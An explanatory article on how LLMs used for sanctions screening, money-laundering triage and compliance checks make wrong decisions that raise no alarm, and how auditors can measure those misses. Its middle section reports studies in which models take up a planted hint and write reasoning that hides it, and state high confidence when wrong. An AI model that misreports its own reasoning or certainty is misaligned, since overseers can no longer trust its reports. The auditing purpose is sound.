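# Silent failures in generative models used for compliance checks and security decisions, and how to audit them

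## What a silent failure is and why it leaves no trace

A silent failure is a wrong decision that raises no error, alarm or complaint when a system makes it. For example, a bank's screening software might clear a payment to a sanctioned company, or a security tool might close an alert about a real break-in. The payment goes through or the alert leaves the queue, and the log shows a completed task. If anyone learns of the mistake, they learn of it later from another source, such as a police inquiry.

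Generative models now make many decisions of this kind. A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text one fragment at a time. Most of those used in business are large language models (LLMs). Four of their uses matter here. In matching, the model decides whether two records, such as a new customer's details and a sanctions list entry, refer to the same person or firm. In document checks, it compares a document, such as a loan file, with a written rule and returns a verdict. In alert triage, it decides how to handle a warning from another automatic system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes the options for a money-laundering alert as dismiss, monitor or escalate. The fourth use is writing program code, or the access rules that determine who may open which file. An access rule that still admits a contractor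 who left last year produces no error for the contractor or anyone else who uses it.

Most other failures get noticed. When a program crashes, the case stays in the queue and somebody restarts the job. When a model refuses to answer, the case has no verdict and a person has to supply one. A visible error either produces something a reader can recognise as wrong, such as a birth date in 2205, or affects someone with a reason to object, such as a customer whose account the bank has wrongly frozen. A money launderer will not tell the bank that it wrongly let a transfer through.

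Nobody has a good count of silent failures. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 36 public incidents by how they came to light and labelled 19 of them (53%) silent, meaning that no alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a complaint revealed them. The percentage is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because the labels are Bajaj's own and the list includes only failures that surfaced. Ordinary monitoring tracks error rates, response times and availability, which register whether a reply came, so a wrong clearance that arrives promptly and in the right format triggers no alert.

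The models have the same trouble with the data they receive. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks with software tools and sabotaged one tool call per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three newer frontier models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with a silent fault. Telling them to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but their accuracy on fault-free runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. A triage model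 that receives only half of a customer's payment history may well clear the customer on that half.

### Counting the misses

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises 100,000 alerts and a model triages them. Of these, 500 are truly suspicious. The model flags 300 of the 500 for an investigator and clears the other 200. It also flags 1,000 harmless alerts.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
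| Truly suspicious | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,500 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,300 | 98,700 | 100,000 |

The 200 are misses, or false negatives, which the model cleared but should have flagged. The 1,000 are false alarms, or false positives. Three percentages summarise the table, and they give very different impressions.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (300 + 98,500) / 100,000 = 98.8%.
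- Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the model flagged: 300 / 500 = 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that were truly bad: 300 / 1,300 = 23%.

When bad cases are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. A model that cleared every alert without reading it would be 99.5% accurate, which is better than this model.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports on a conventional machine-learning model, not a generative one, run on 1.43 million labelled transactions. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. It missed 1,633 laundering transactions, so its recall was below 4%. An investigator who saw only those 72 alerts would think the tool was excellent. A crude rule based on large amounts and cross-border transfers caught 525 of the laundering transactions but raised about 150,000 alerts.

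A small random sample of the bank's cleared alerts would probably include none of the 200 misses. The misses are 40% of the suspicious cases but only 0.2% of the cleared alerts, so a random sample of 100 cleared alerts has about an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − (1 − 200/98,700)^100). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the bank would have to review nearly 1,500.

A review that finds no misses only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. Statisticians estimate that limit with a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving gives p of roughly 3/n, a good approximation once n passes 30. So if a review of 100 cleared alerts finds no misses, the system could still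 be missing a case in 3% of clearances, which here means almost 3,000 missed cases.

The rule is more useful when the bank starts from cases it already knows to be bad. If the model flags all of 30 known laundering cases, its miss rate (the share of bad cases it clears) is at most about 10%. If it flags all of 300, the bound drops to about 1%. These bounds hold only if the test cases resemble the bad cases in real work and are independent of one another. Thirty spellings of one sanctioned name are not independent, so they count as far fewer than 30 cases.

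### Why the firm's own records overstate recall

In the example, investigators open the 1,300 flagged alerts and confirm 300. Nobody opens the other 98,700. The bank's files therefore contain 300 suspicious cases, all flagged, and recall computed from those files is 100%. If the police later tell the bank about 20 of the missed cases, measured recall falls to 300 out of 320, or 94%, while true recall is still 60%.

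False alarms, meanwhile, are all visible, because an investigator has to spend time on each one. This skews managers' efforts toward reducing them. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) cites an estimate that over 90% of money-laundering alerts are false alarms. The bank it studied responded by automatically closing its lowest-scoring alerts, and it had a dedicated team evaluate the closed alerts. Without such a team, if a change removed 500 false alarms and added 50 misses, managers would see only the drop in false alarms.

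Doctors have known this problem for decades as verification bias. Men whose prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test falls below a threshold do not normally get a biopsy, so doctors know little about how many of them have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that if only positive results go on to the definitive test, sensitivity (the medical term for recall) comes out too high. The corresponding term in machine learning is selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases get a known outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

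The best-known statistical correction, by Begg and Greenes, takes the disease rate among the negative patients who did get the definitive test and applies it to all the negatives. Suppose the bank's reviewers use this method after checking 100 of the 98,700 cleared alerts. Usually they find no misses, and the corrected recall is 100%. If they find exactly one, the method infers 987 misses and puts recall at 23%. Neither estimate is close to 60%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concluded in 2008 that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives to work with, so the only remedy is to check more cleared cases.

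The gap in the records also affects the next model. *AMLgentex* (2025), which builds simulated data for money laundering research, lists wrongly closed cases among the sources of bad training labels. A missed case stays in the archive labeled harmless, so when the bank tests a replacement model on that archive, repeating the mistake is scored as correct and flagging the case is scored as a false alarm.

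### What generative models add

Everything so far also applies to a 1990s rule engine. Generative models make a wrong clearance harder to spot, first because they justify it in a paragraph that reads like an analyst's note, where an older system produced a score. Torres and colleagues warn that a plausible but incorrect rationale becomes a compliance problem once it influences decisions without evidence anyone can check.

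Such a rationale may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to a question. The models usually adopted it, then wrote out a derivation as if they had reached the answer themselves. Of two 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have cautioned that tests of this type can overstate the problem. Still, an earlier reviewer's note in a customer file saying "looks fine" is also a hint, so the same problem could arise in a compliance check.

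A model can even present a malfunction as a finding. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a continuously running personal-assistant system. In one, a bug filled a data file with error messages. The downstream language model, which was meant to find trends, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the software platform Hugging Face, and the system delivered it as a routine digest.

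Verdicts also vary between identical runs. Operators usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both and had models judge the same pairs of answers ten times. The main judge flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on one benchmark. On the items where it ever wavered, it flipped about 40%. Across judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The main judge's list of top-ranked models was the same all ten times because the flips averaged out. That stability doesn't help a compliance officer, who usually gets one run per case and can't tell whether a second would have reversed the verdict. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a higher rate, with 21.2% of outcomes changing on an identical rerun, and cautions that comparing two answers is a different task from classification.

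*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests a task closer to compliance work. Its judges read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answer safe or unsafe. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts differed between identical runs. The researchers also reworded the policy, and three people certified that the meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. This was mostly a weakness of small, cheap models. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no extra flips from rewording, although 6.3% of its verdicts differed between identical runs. Because a judge that ignored the policy would also be stable under rewording, the researchers swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, and the verdicts moved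 almost entirely in the expected direction.

Asking the model how sure it is, and sending the unsure clearances to a person, works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six companies' flagship models on 41 questions about a synthetic folder of finance documents. GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its folder held only the relevant documents. With irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more under the study's original scoring, and about half did under a revised one. This was a small test by a company author, but larger tests also suggest that stated confidence can be unreliable.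 *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that overconfidence grows on hard tasks, where a bank would most want a warning.

### Audits, tests and monitors

Testing, monitoring and auditing can all reveal misses, but people often use the terms loosely. Testing means running the system on cases with known answers, usually before release or after a change. Monitoring means continuously tracking signals from the live system, such as the share of alerts it flags. Auditing means comparing the system's past decisions with independent evidence, and a good audit also checks whether the tests and monitors work.

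For the bank, a test would run the model on those 300 known laundering cases. Monitoring would detect a fall in the flagged share from 1.3% of alerts to 0.9%. It would not reveal that the model had missed 40% of suspicious cases since its first day, because the flagged share would have stayed the same. In an audit, investigators would examine cleared alerts from scratch, without seeing the model's reasoning. The audit would need the sample sizes worked out above.

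Wu's incident log gives some evidence of how well automatic checks catch silent failures, though it covers only one system with one operator. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and 827 other automatic checks. Yet people reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, which had stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. Unit tests found almost none, partly because the log excludes bugs that tests caught early. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and concluded that the automatic checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while the checks added afterwards would block a repeat of 13. (Wu calls these checks audits, but in the terms used here they are closer to tests.) For months, 67 checks had been passing while running an empty string of code. Wu discovered this by breaking something on purpose and finding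 that no alarm went off. Planting a known bad case in this way takes little effort, and it tests the safeguard as well as the model.

How much an auditor can find also depends on access. A black-box audit sees only the model's inputs and outputs, which is all that most customers of a commercial model can get. It still allows counterfactual tests, in which the auditor changes one part of the input, such as the rule or a planted hint, and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. A white-box audit can also inspect the model's internals. Barez and colleagues judge that counterfactual tests can expose a hidden hint, but that some shortcuts can be detected only by inspecting the internals. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one. Researchers tracing its internal computation found that it had partly relied on something like a memorised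 table of approximate sums.

Such an inspection examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the answer the model is producing is likely to be correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a readable internal signal of their own accuracy, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. A probe might therefore detect a doubtful clearance that the model presents as near certain. However, training a probe requires examples with known answers, and the bank's records lack these for cleared cases.

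## Matching names against sanctions lists

Governments publish sanctions lists of the people and companies that banks may not serve, so an auditor who needs cases with known answers can take them from these lists.

A bank loads sanctions lists, such as those of the UK, the EU and the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It then compares the names in customer applications and payment messages with the entries on those lists. A matching algorithm gives each pair of names a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the bank's chosen threshold, the system raises an alert, and an analyst compares the date of birth and other details. If the score is below the threshold, the customer or payment goes through without anyone seeing the pair.

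According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the agency's public search tool combines Jaro-Winkler, which compares characters, with Soundex, which turns a name into a short code for its sound. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a match threshold and leaves users to choose one based on their own risk assessment.

### One name, both errors

The simplest matching method is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Dividing that count by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity score.

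Suppose a list contains the invented name Dmitry Zhelyabin, which is 16 characters long including the space. Three customers apply for accounts.

| Customer | Listed person? | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitri Jeliabine | Yes, in a French-style spelling | 5 | 69 |
| Dmitry Zhelyakin | No | 1 | 94 |
| Dmitry Belyanin | No | 3 | 81 |

With a threshold of 85, the bank flags the innocent Zhelyakin and clears the sanctioned man. To catch him, it would have to lower the threshold to 68, which would also flag Belyanin and many others. Soundex doesn't solve the problem, because its code keeps the first letter of the name, so the two spellings of the surname become Z415 and J415.

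*Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes a similar case from February 2023. A sanctioned person used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. The passport left out the middle name and spelled the other two names slightly differently from the sanctions list, using common alternative transliterations of Russian letters. The sanctions screen raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.

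A separate check for people in prominent public positions did raise an alert the day after the account opened, because the commercial list it used included the passport spelling. The bank therefore already had the spelling that would have identified the customer. The reviewer found the sanctions but wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted them. Four days later, an investigation of a related account revealed the mistake. The bank paid a £160,000 penalty.

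### The Federal Reserve comparison

A language model may match Zhelyabin with Jeliabine, two spellings of the same Russian name. In the Federal Reserve Board working paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether such models beat conventional matching, but they used organisation names and street addresses, not personal names.

The researchers took 260 names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists, covering Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the UK and the US. They compared each of these 689 strings with itself, an unrelated string, a close variant that should match and a close variant that should not. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the matching variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the non-matching one was "Mellot Insurance Corp." OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the close variants in batches of about 25,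 and the researchers reviewed them. This produced 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches.

Eight models scored every pair from 0 to 100. They were a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Mistral Large and Mistral Small, and Nova Pro and Nova Micro from Amazon. The prompt included a few example pairs. Leaving these out, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, made almost no difference.

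The conventional baselines, known as fuzzy matching, were edit distance, Jaro-Winkler, token sort, token set and weighted ratio. Token sort puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them. Token set separates the words that two names share from the rest. The weighted ratio tries several methods, adjusts their scores and keeps the highest. Allen and Hatfield applied thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95 and averaged the results.

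Compared with the weighted ratio, the best baseline, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms and detected about 11% more true matches. The smaller models cut false alarms by 80%, with the same gain in detection. But the larger models took about 180 seconds on average to judge 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds.

### What the 92% and the 11% establish

False alarms fell by a large amount against every baseline, but the gain in detection was smaller against better baselines. The gain was 40% over the average of the four simpler methods on raw text. Expanding abbreviations such as "ltd" to full words reduced it to about 17%, and switching to the weighted ratio reduced it to 11%. A bank that has tuned its matcher carefully might gain less.

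The average gain over thresholds also hides large differences between them, so each bank needs the figure for its own threshold. Fuzzy matchers lose recall quickly as the threshold rises, while the language models' recall barely moves. In an invented example, a model catches 95% of true matches at all four thresholds, while a fuzzy matcher catches 94%, 90%, 84% and 74% as the threshold rises from 80 to 95. The fuzzy matcher's average is 85.5%, so the model's average relative gain is 11%. But a bank that runs its matcher at 80 would gain only 1%, and a bank at 95 would gain 28%.

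My biggest reservation is about using the variants to represent evasion. Most of the matching ones differ only in clerical details, such as a shortened "Limited" or a missing full stop. The non-matching ones include "NVC International" for "NPC International", and the study counts an alert on that pair as a false alarm. But a sanctioned firm trying to evade screening might change exactly one letter. A model that confidently clears such pairs scores well in this test, yet some of the false alarms it seems to avoid could be missed matches in real work.

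The variants also don't cover the hardest names. All ten countries use the Roman alphabet, but Allen and Hatfield note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common origin languages on OFAC's lists. Much evasion doesn't involve spelling, and a name matcher can't connect a sanctioned person to a company in a cousin's name. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, lists relatives, intermediaries and complex ownership chains among the routes that customers used.

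### Sending only the hard pairs to a model

To reduce the delay, Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade, in which a fast method handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a slower one. Their cascade flags exact matches immediately and computes the weighted ratio for every other pair. It scores a pair 0 if the ratio is below 45 and 100 if it is above 98. It sends only the remaining pairs to a language model.

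This cut the larger models' average time for 400 pairs from 180 seconds to 99, and the fastest of them took 49. Accuracy hardly changed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, was around 99% for each system. However, the researchers chose the bounds of 45 and 98 by looking at results on the test data, so similar accuracy on that data was likely. A bank would have to check the bounds on names that weren't used to set them.

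The lower bound matters most for silent failures, because pairs that score below it never reach the model. A name in Cyrillic shares almost no characters with its Latin spelling, so unless the bank first converts one to the other's alphabet, the cascade would clear the pair however good the model is.

OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned and politically exposed people, uses a different cascade to find duplicate records in its own data. *How LLMs are changing screening* describes the process. A conventional matcher proposes a pair of records, one model decides whether they match, and a second model looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the models disagree, a person decides. This process caught a proposed merger of the records of two Chinese politicians who had the same name but represented different provinces, though it can't catch a mistake that both models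 make.

### Personal names and other scripts

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested personal names, which the Federal Reserve study left out. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, used people on the UK and EU lists to create 1,200 synthetic customers who should be caught, 200 for each of six ways of writing a name. Huyut first screened them using a fuzzy matcher with a threshold of 85. A second run added embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that can place different spellings of a name close together.

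| How the name was written | Recall, fuzzy only | Recall, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Changed word order or dropped part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |
| All | 93.1% | 94.9% |

The matcher scored 93.1% overall but missed 62 of the 200 people whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. It would score far lower at a bank with many such customers.

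Three open-weight language models then reviewed the alerts against a written policy. They sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second reviewer, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on dates of birth. They also cleared 17 to 25 of the listed people whose alerts they reviewed (1.5% to 2.2%). The matcher had already missed another 83 listed people.

The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model treated small date discrepancies as proof of a different person, although the policy prohibited this. Google's Gemma treated reordered or mistyped names as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Alibaba's Qwen correctly found that the name and date could match but cleared the customer anyway. An automatic check that compares the model's written findings with its decision would catch that last error with almost no extra work. For the other errors, Huyut recommends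 that people review a sample of the alerts the model cleared.

A single accuracy score can hide missed matches. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a rule-based matcher on samples from 755,540 labelled pairs of records, ranking them mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% and the rule-based matcher 91.3%, but Claude missed 8% of true matches and the matcher only 0.6%. GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 99%, and missed 0.9%. An automatic search for similar records had selected the pairs, so these miss rates exclude any records of the same person that shared no searchable features.

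The models' errors were concentrated partly in names written in different scripts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. With prompts in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. In both scripts it rejected over 98% of the pairs that named different people, so its low false-alarm rate did not reveal the problem.

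### Seeding the stream and sweeping the threshold

An auditor can measure these losses by seeding the stream of customers or payments with listed names and altered versions of them. The auditor then counts how many raise an alert. The seeds should go through the whole live system, because some failures occur before any matching starts. In its own tests, the FCA found systems that excluded one-word names by default, and others where an honorific or other title lowered the match score below the threshold. Some long names raised no alert because they exceeded a character limit. Several firms had to ask their software vendor to explain the failures.

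Such tests matter because a bank may never see a true match. Of the firms that repeatedly screened their customers, 95% told the FCA they had found no true matches since 2022. A firm could report this because it had no sanctioned customers or because its screening was broken. In the FCA's tests, 90% of alerts identified the right party when the name was exact, and 75% did when it differed slightly. As worded, these figures are shares of alerts, so they don't show how many test names raised no alert.

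The auditor then applies thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95 to the same scores and records the misses and false alarms at each. The results should be separate for each script and language, which requires many seeds. If 300 seeds are spread evenly over ten languages and all raise alerts, the upper bound on the miss rate in each language is still about 10% by the rule of three.

Testing a range of cut-offs is less informative when a language model states its own score. In the Federal Reserve study, those scores clustered near 0 and 100, and a true match scored at 3 would be missed at any sensible cut-off. Gopal and colleagues instead used the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". On 120 held-out Devanagari pairs, moving the cut-off raised the share of same-person pairs recognised from 6% to 81%, while false alarms rose from 1% to 5%. The model could already distinguish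 many of these pairs, but its original cut-off was wrong for that script.

They also trained a probe on the model's activations for Latin-script names. It recognised 88% of the Devanagari pairs, with under 2% false alarms. A simple classifier based on spelling overlap did just as well, but a similar probe outperformed it when the researchers chose non-matching names that looked more alike.

Seeds can be wrong too. Huyut's date rule should have caught every listed person who raised an alert, but it missed some because a bug had given 21 of the synthetic customers dates of birth that conflicted with the list. Huyut had registered a safety test in advance, which allowed a model's miss rate to exceed the rule's by at most two percentage points. All three models passed with those 21 customers included, but none passed without them. Running a simple rule with predictable answers on the same seeds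 is an easy way to find such mistakes.

### Screening the news about a customer

Banks also search for adverse media, meaning public reports that link a customer to crime or corruption. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system from the University of Luxembourg that does this with a language model. The system searches the web for the customer's name and splits the top ten results into passages. For each page, the model receives the most relevant passages and scores from 0 to 1 whether the page describes this person, how negative it is, and how risky the reported activity is. A final prompt turns these scores into one risk score with a written justification.

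The researchers tested three models on four groups: prolific computer scientists (the clean group), politically exposed people, people on regulators' watchlists and people under US sanctions. The mean scores were as follows.

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
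| Watchlist | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The groups' scores are in the expected order, but the labels record only which list each person came from. Nobody established whether adverse news about each person existed, so the low watchlist scores could mean that there was little such news or that the system missed it. For sanctioned people, the search may just have returned the sanctions announcement, which a list check would find with less work. Well-known academics are also an easy comparison group, and an ordinary customer who shares a name with a convicted fraudster would be a harder test.

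The paper gives no recall or false-alarm rate, and mean scores can't replace them. GPT-4.1-Mini's mean of 0.73 could come from a group in which four-fifths score 0.9 and the rest, who would be missed, score 0.05. The system can also miss people without any sign of a problem in the score, because it covers only English-language sources and logs pages it can't read but leaves them out of the score. If the only report of a conviction is in Turkish, or on a page that fails to load, the customer may score as low as someone with no convictions. To measure this, an auditor could list people with known convictions, record the language of the coverage, and count how many the system clears.

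## Compliance verdicts that do not depend on the rule

A compliance checker compares a case with a written rule, so its verdict should change when the rule changes in a way that matters. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept some for 400 days. A guard model, trained to judge whether a text breaks a policy, flags the case. It still flags the case when the rule is removed from its input.

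Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* to introduce a fault they call rule blindness. Flagging the 400-day case is correct under the 90-day rule, even if the guard reacts only to how the case sounds. But if the company shortens the limit to 30 days, such a guard may clear data kept for 60 days, and last year's accuracy figure won't show the error.

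That audit, from the AI research lab Lexsi Labs, appeared in August 2026. The same four researchers published a second one in October.

### Editing the rule and counting changed verdicts

For the October audit, *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) held each case fixed and edited the rule in three ways.

- Delete: they left the rule field empty.
- Swap: they inserted the most common rule from another, randomly chosen area of regulation.
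- Negate: they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not".

If V(d, R) is the verdict on case d under rule R, and R′ is the edited rule, the measure is

changed-verdict rate = (number of cases where V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′)) / (number of cases).

A rate of 0 means the edit never made a difference. The researchers ran five open models on 20 domains, including EU data protection law, anti-money-laundering rules and Reddit's policies. They drew 200 cases from each domain, except one that had only 146, and about half the cases were violations. Only about a quarter of the cases came with a rule containing "must" or "shall", so the negation results are based on fewer cases.

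| Model | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule | Changed by deletion | Changed by swap | Changed by negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

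Across all three edits, verdicts changed in 1.3% of trials for the guard model and in 7.0% to 9.4% for the general-purpose models. Two of the models were slightly more accurate without the rule.

Sadhu and colleagues compare these rates with chance. If a model tossed a coin for every verdict, half its verdicts would change after an edit. A model that strongly favours one answer would change less often even at random, so they also calculate a chance rate for each model. If p is the share of "compliant" verdicts before the edit and q is the share afterwards, the chance rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This is 48% to 50% for the general-purpose models, but only 1.9% for the guard, which answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time before the edits and 99.6% afterwards. All five models changed their verdicts at rates significantly below their own chance rates.

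This comparison shows only that the verdicts aren't random. A model that looked only at the case would score 0%, but nobody knows what a perfect checker would score. Finding out would require working out the right verdict under every edited rule. When the rule is deleted, there may be no right verdict, since the prompt allowed only "Compliant" or "Non-compliant" and a sensible reviewer would ask where the rule was. The rates are also close to those Weng and colleagues found between identical runs, although that study used different models and a different task.

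Llama Guard's result mostly reflects a mismatch between tool and task. Meta trained it on 14 fixed categories of harmful content, such as violent crime, and the researchers put regulatory text where those categories belong. Its accuracy and its share of "compliant" answers imply that it caught only about 3% of the violations. A firm that used it this way would rarely see an alert.

### Cases that give away the verdict

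The general-purpose models may not have needed the rule. Most people would say that a firm that hid a data breach from its customers for a year had committed a violation, even without reading the law. If the cases were this easy, that would explain the low changed-verdict rates.

The way the cases were made supports this objection. Both audits use the dataset from *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which was built from 12,985 rules. For each rule, a search agent running on the model Grok-4.1 looked for real incidents online, summarised the background and labelled the incident as complying or violating. The agent was instructed to avoid words that would reveal the label, but it didn't always succeed. One summary says the Dutch bank ING took up to 90 days to answer requests from financial intelligence units, the state agencies that investigate suspicious payments, "exceeding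 standard time limits". The rule attached to that case concerns deadlines for exchanges between the agencies themselves. A model that read the rule closely might answer that it doesn't cover banks, which would be an error according to the dataset's label.

In the August audit, Sadhu and colleagues measured how well a case's wording predicts compliance. They used a bag-of-words model, which weighs the words in a text and ignores their order. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen compliant case above a randomly chosen violating one, so guessing scores 50%. Even after they removed the field that states the outcome, the bag-of-words model scored 90% with the rule and 93% without it. A sentiment detector fitted to film reviews scored 91%.

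That detector did especially well in finance, scoring 98.5% on cryptocurrency rules and 97% on electronic money. A high score doesn't show that a model applied the regulation, because a detector of unhappy film reviews can also get one. Hu and colleagues reported that leading language models scored between 95% and 97% on EU financial regulations, and took this as a sign that such models are reliable in finance.

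Sadhu and colleagues found that a bag-of-words model could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks: OmniCompliance, DynaBench, SafePyramid and AIReg-Bench. Its scores ranged from about 90% to 98%. In AIReg-Bench, the style of the documents predicted the labels even though human experts had assigned them. In SafePyramid, the wording of the rule predicts the label instead, and the conversation alone has no predictive value. The model scored 98% on DynaBench, but one trained on the benchmark's separate training set did little better than chance on the test set, so the words that give away the label are specific to that test set.

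The October audit controls for the objection. For each model, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases that it judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2.4% to 4.7% of the sample. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of verdicts in these cases, compared with 8% to 12% overall. The researchers conclude that the models do respond to the rule when the answer depends on it.

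The control is weaker than it appears from those numbers. The researchers chose these cases because the verdict changed when the right rule was removed. Swapping in another rule also removes the right one, so a high rate of changed verdicts was almost guaranteed. Negation is a better test because it keeps the topic and reverses the requirement, and it changed only 33% to 52% of verdicts in this group. Only six cases qualified for all four general-purpose models. The models should have shared more cases if the control had isolated those that can't be decided without the rule.

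So the objection explains much of the October result, and the researchers attribute the low rates more to easy cases than to the models ignoring the rule in every case. Their prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so in some cases the models never received the clause that mattered. The rate was higher on other material. On ContractNLI, where a model decides whether a contract supports a given statement, Llama-3.3-70B changed 31.8% of its verdicts and was right 78.6% of the time. On tasks from LegalBench it changed 25.5%, but its accuracy there was no better than guessing.

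Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before answering did not significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where no edit had changed Llama-3.3-70B's verdict, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. But when a model already gets over 90% of such cases right without using the rule, its accuracy has little room to rise and can't show whether the model has started using the rule.

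### Crossing two rules with two cases

A better test uses cases that nobody can decide without the rule. For example, the two rules could be "delete within 90 days" and "keep for at least one year", and the two cases could be a company that deleted its data after 60 days and one that deleted its data after 400 days.

| | Deleted after 60 days | Deleted after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Compliant | Violation |
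| Keep for at least one year | Violation | Compliant |

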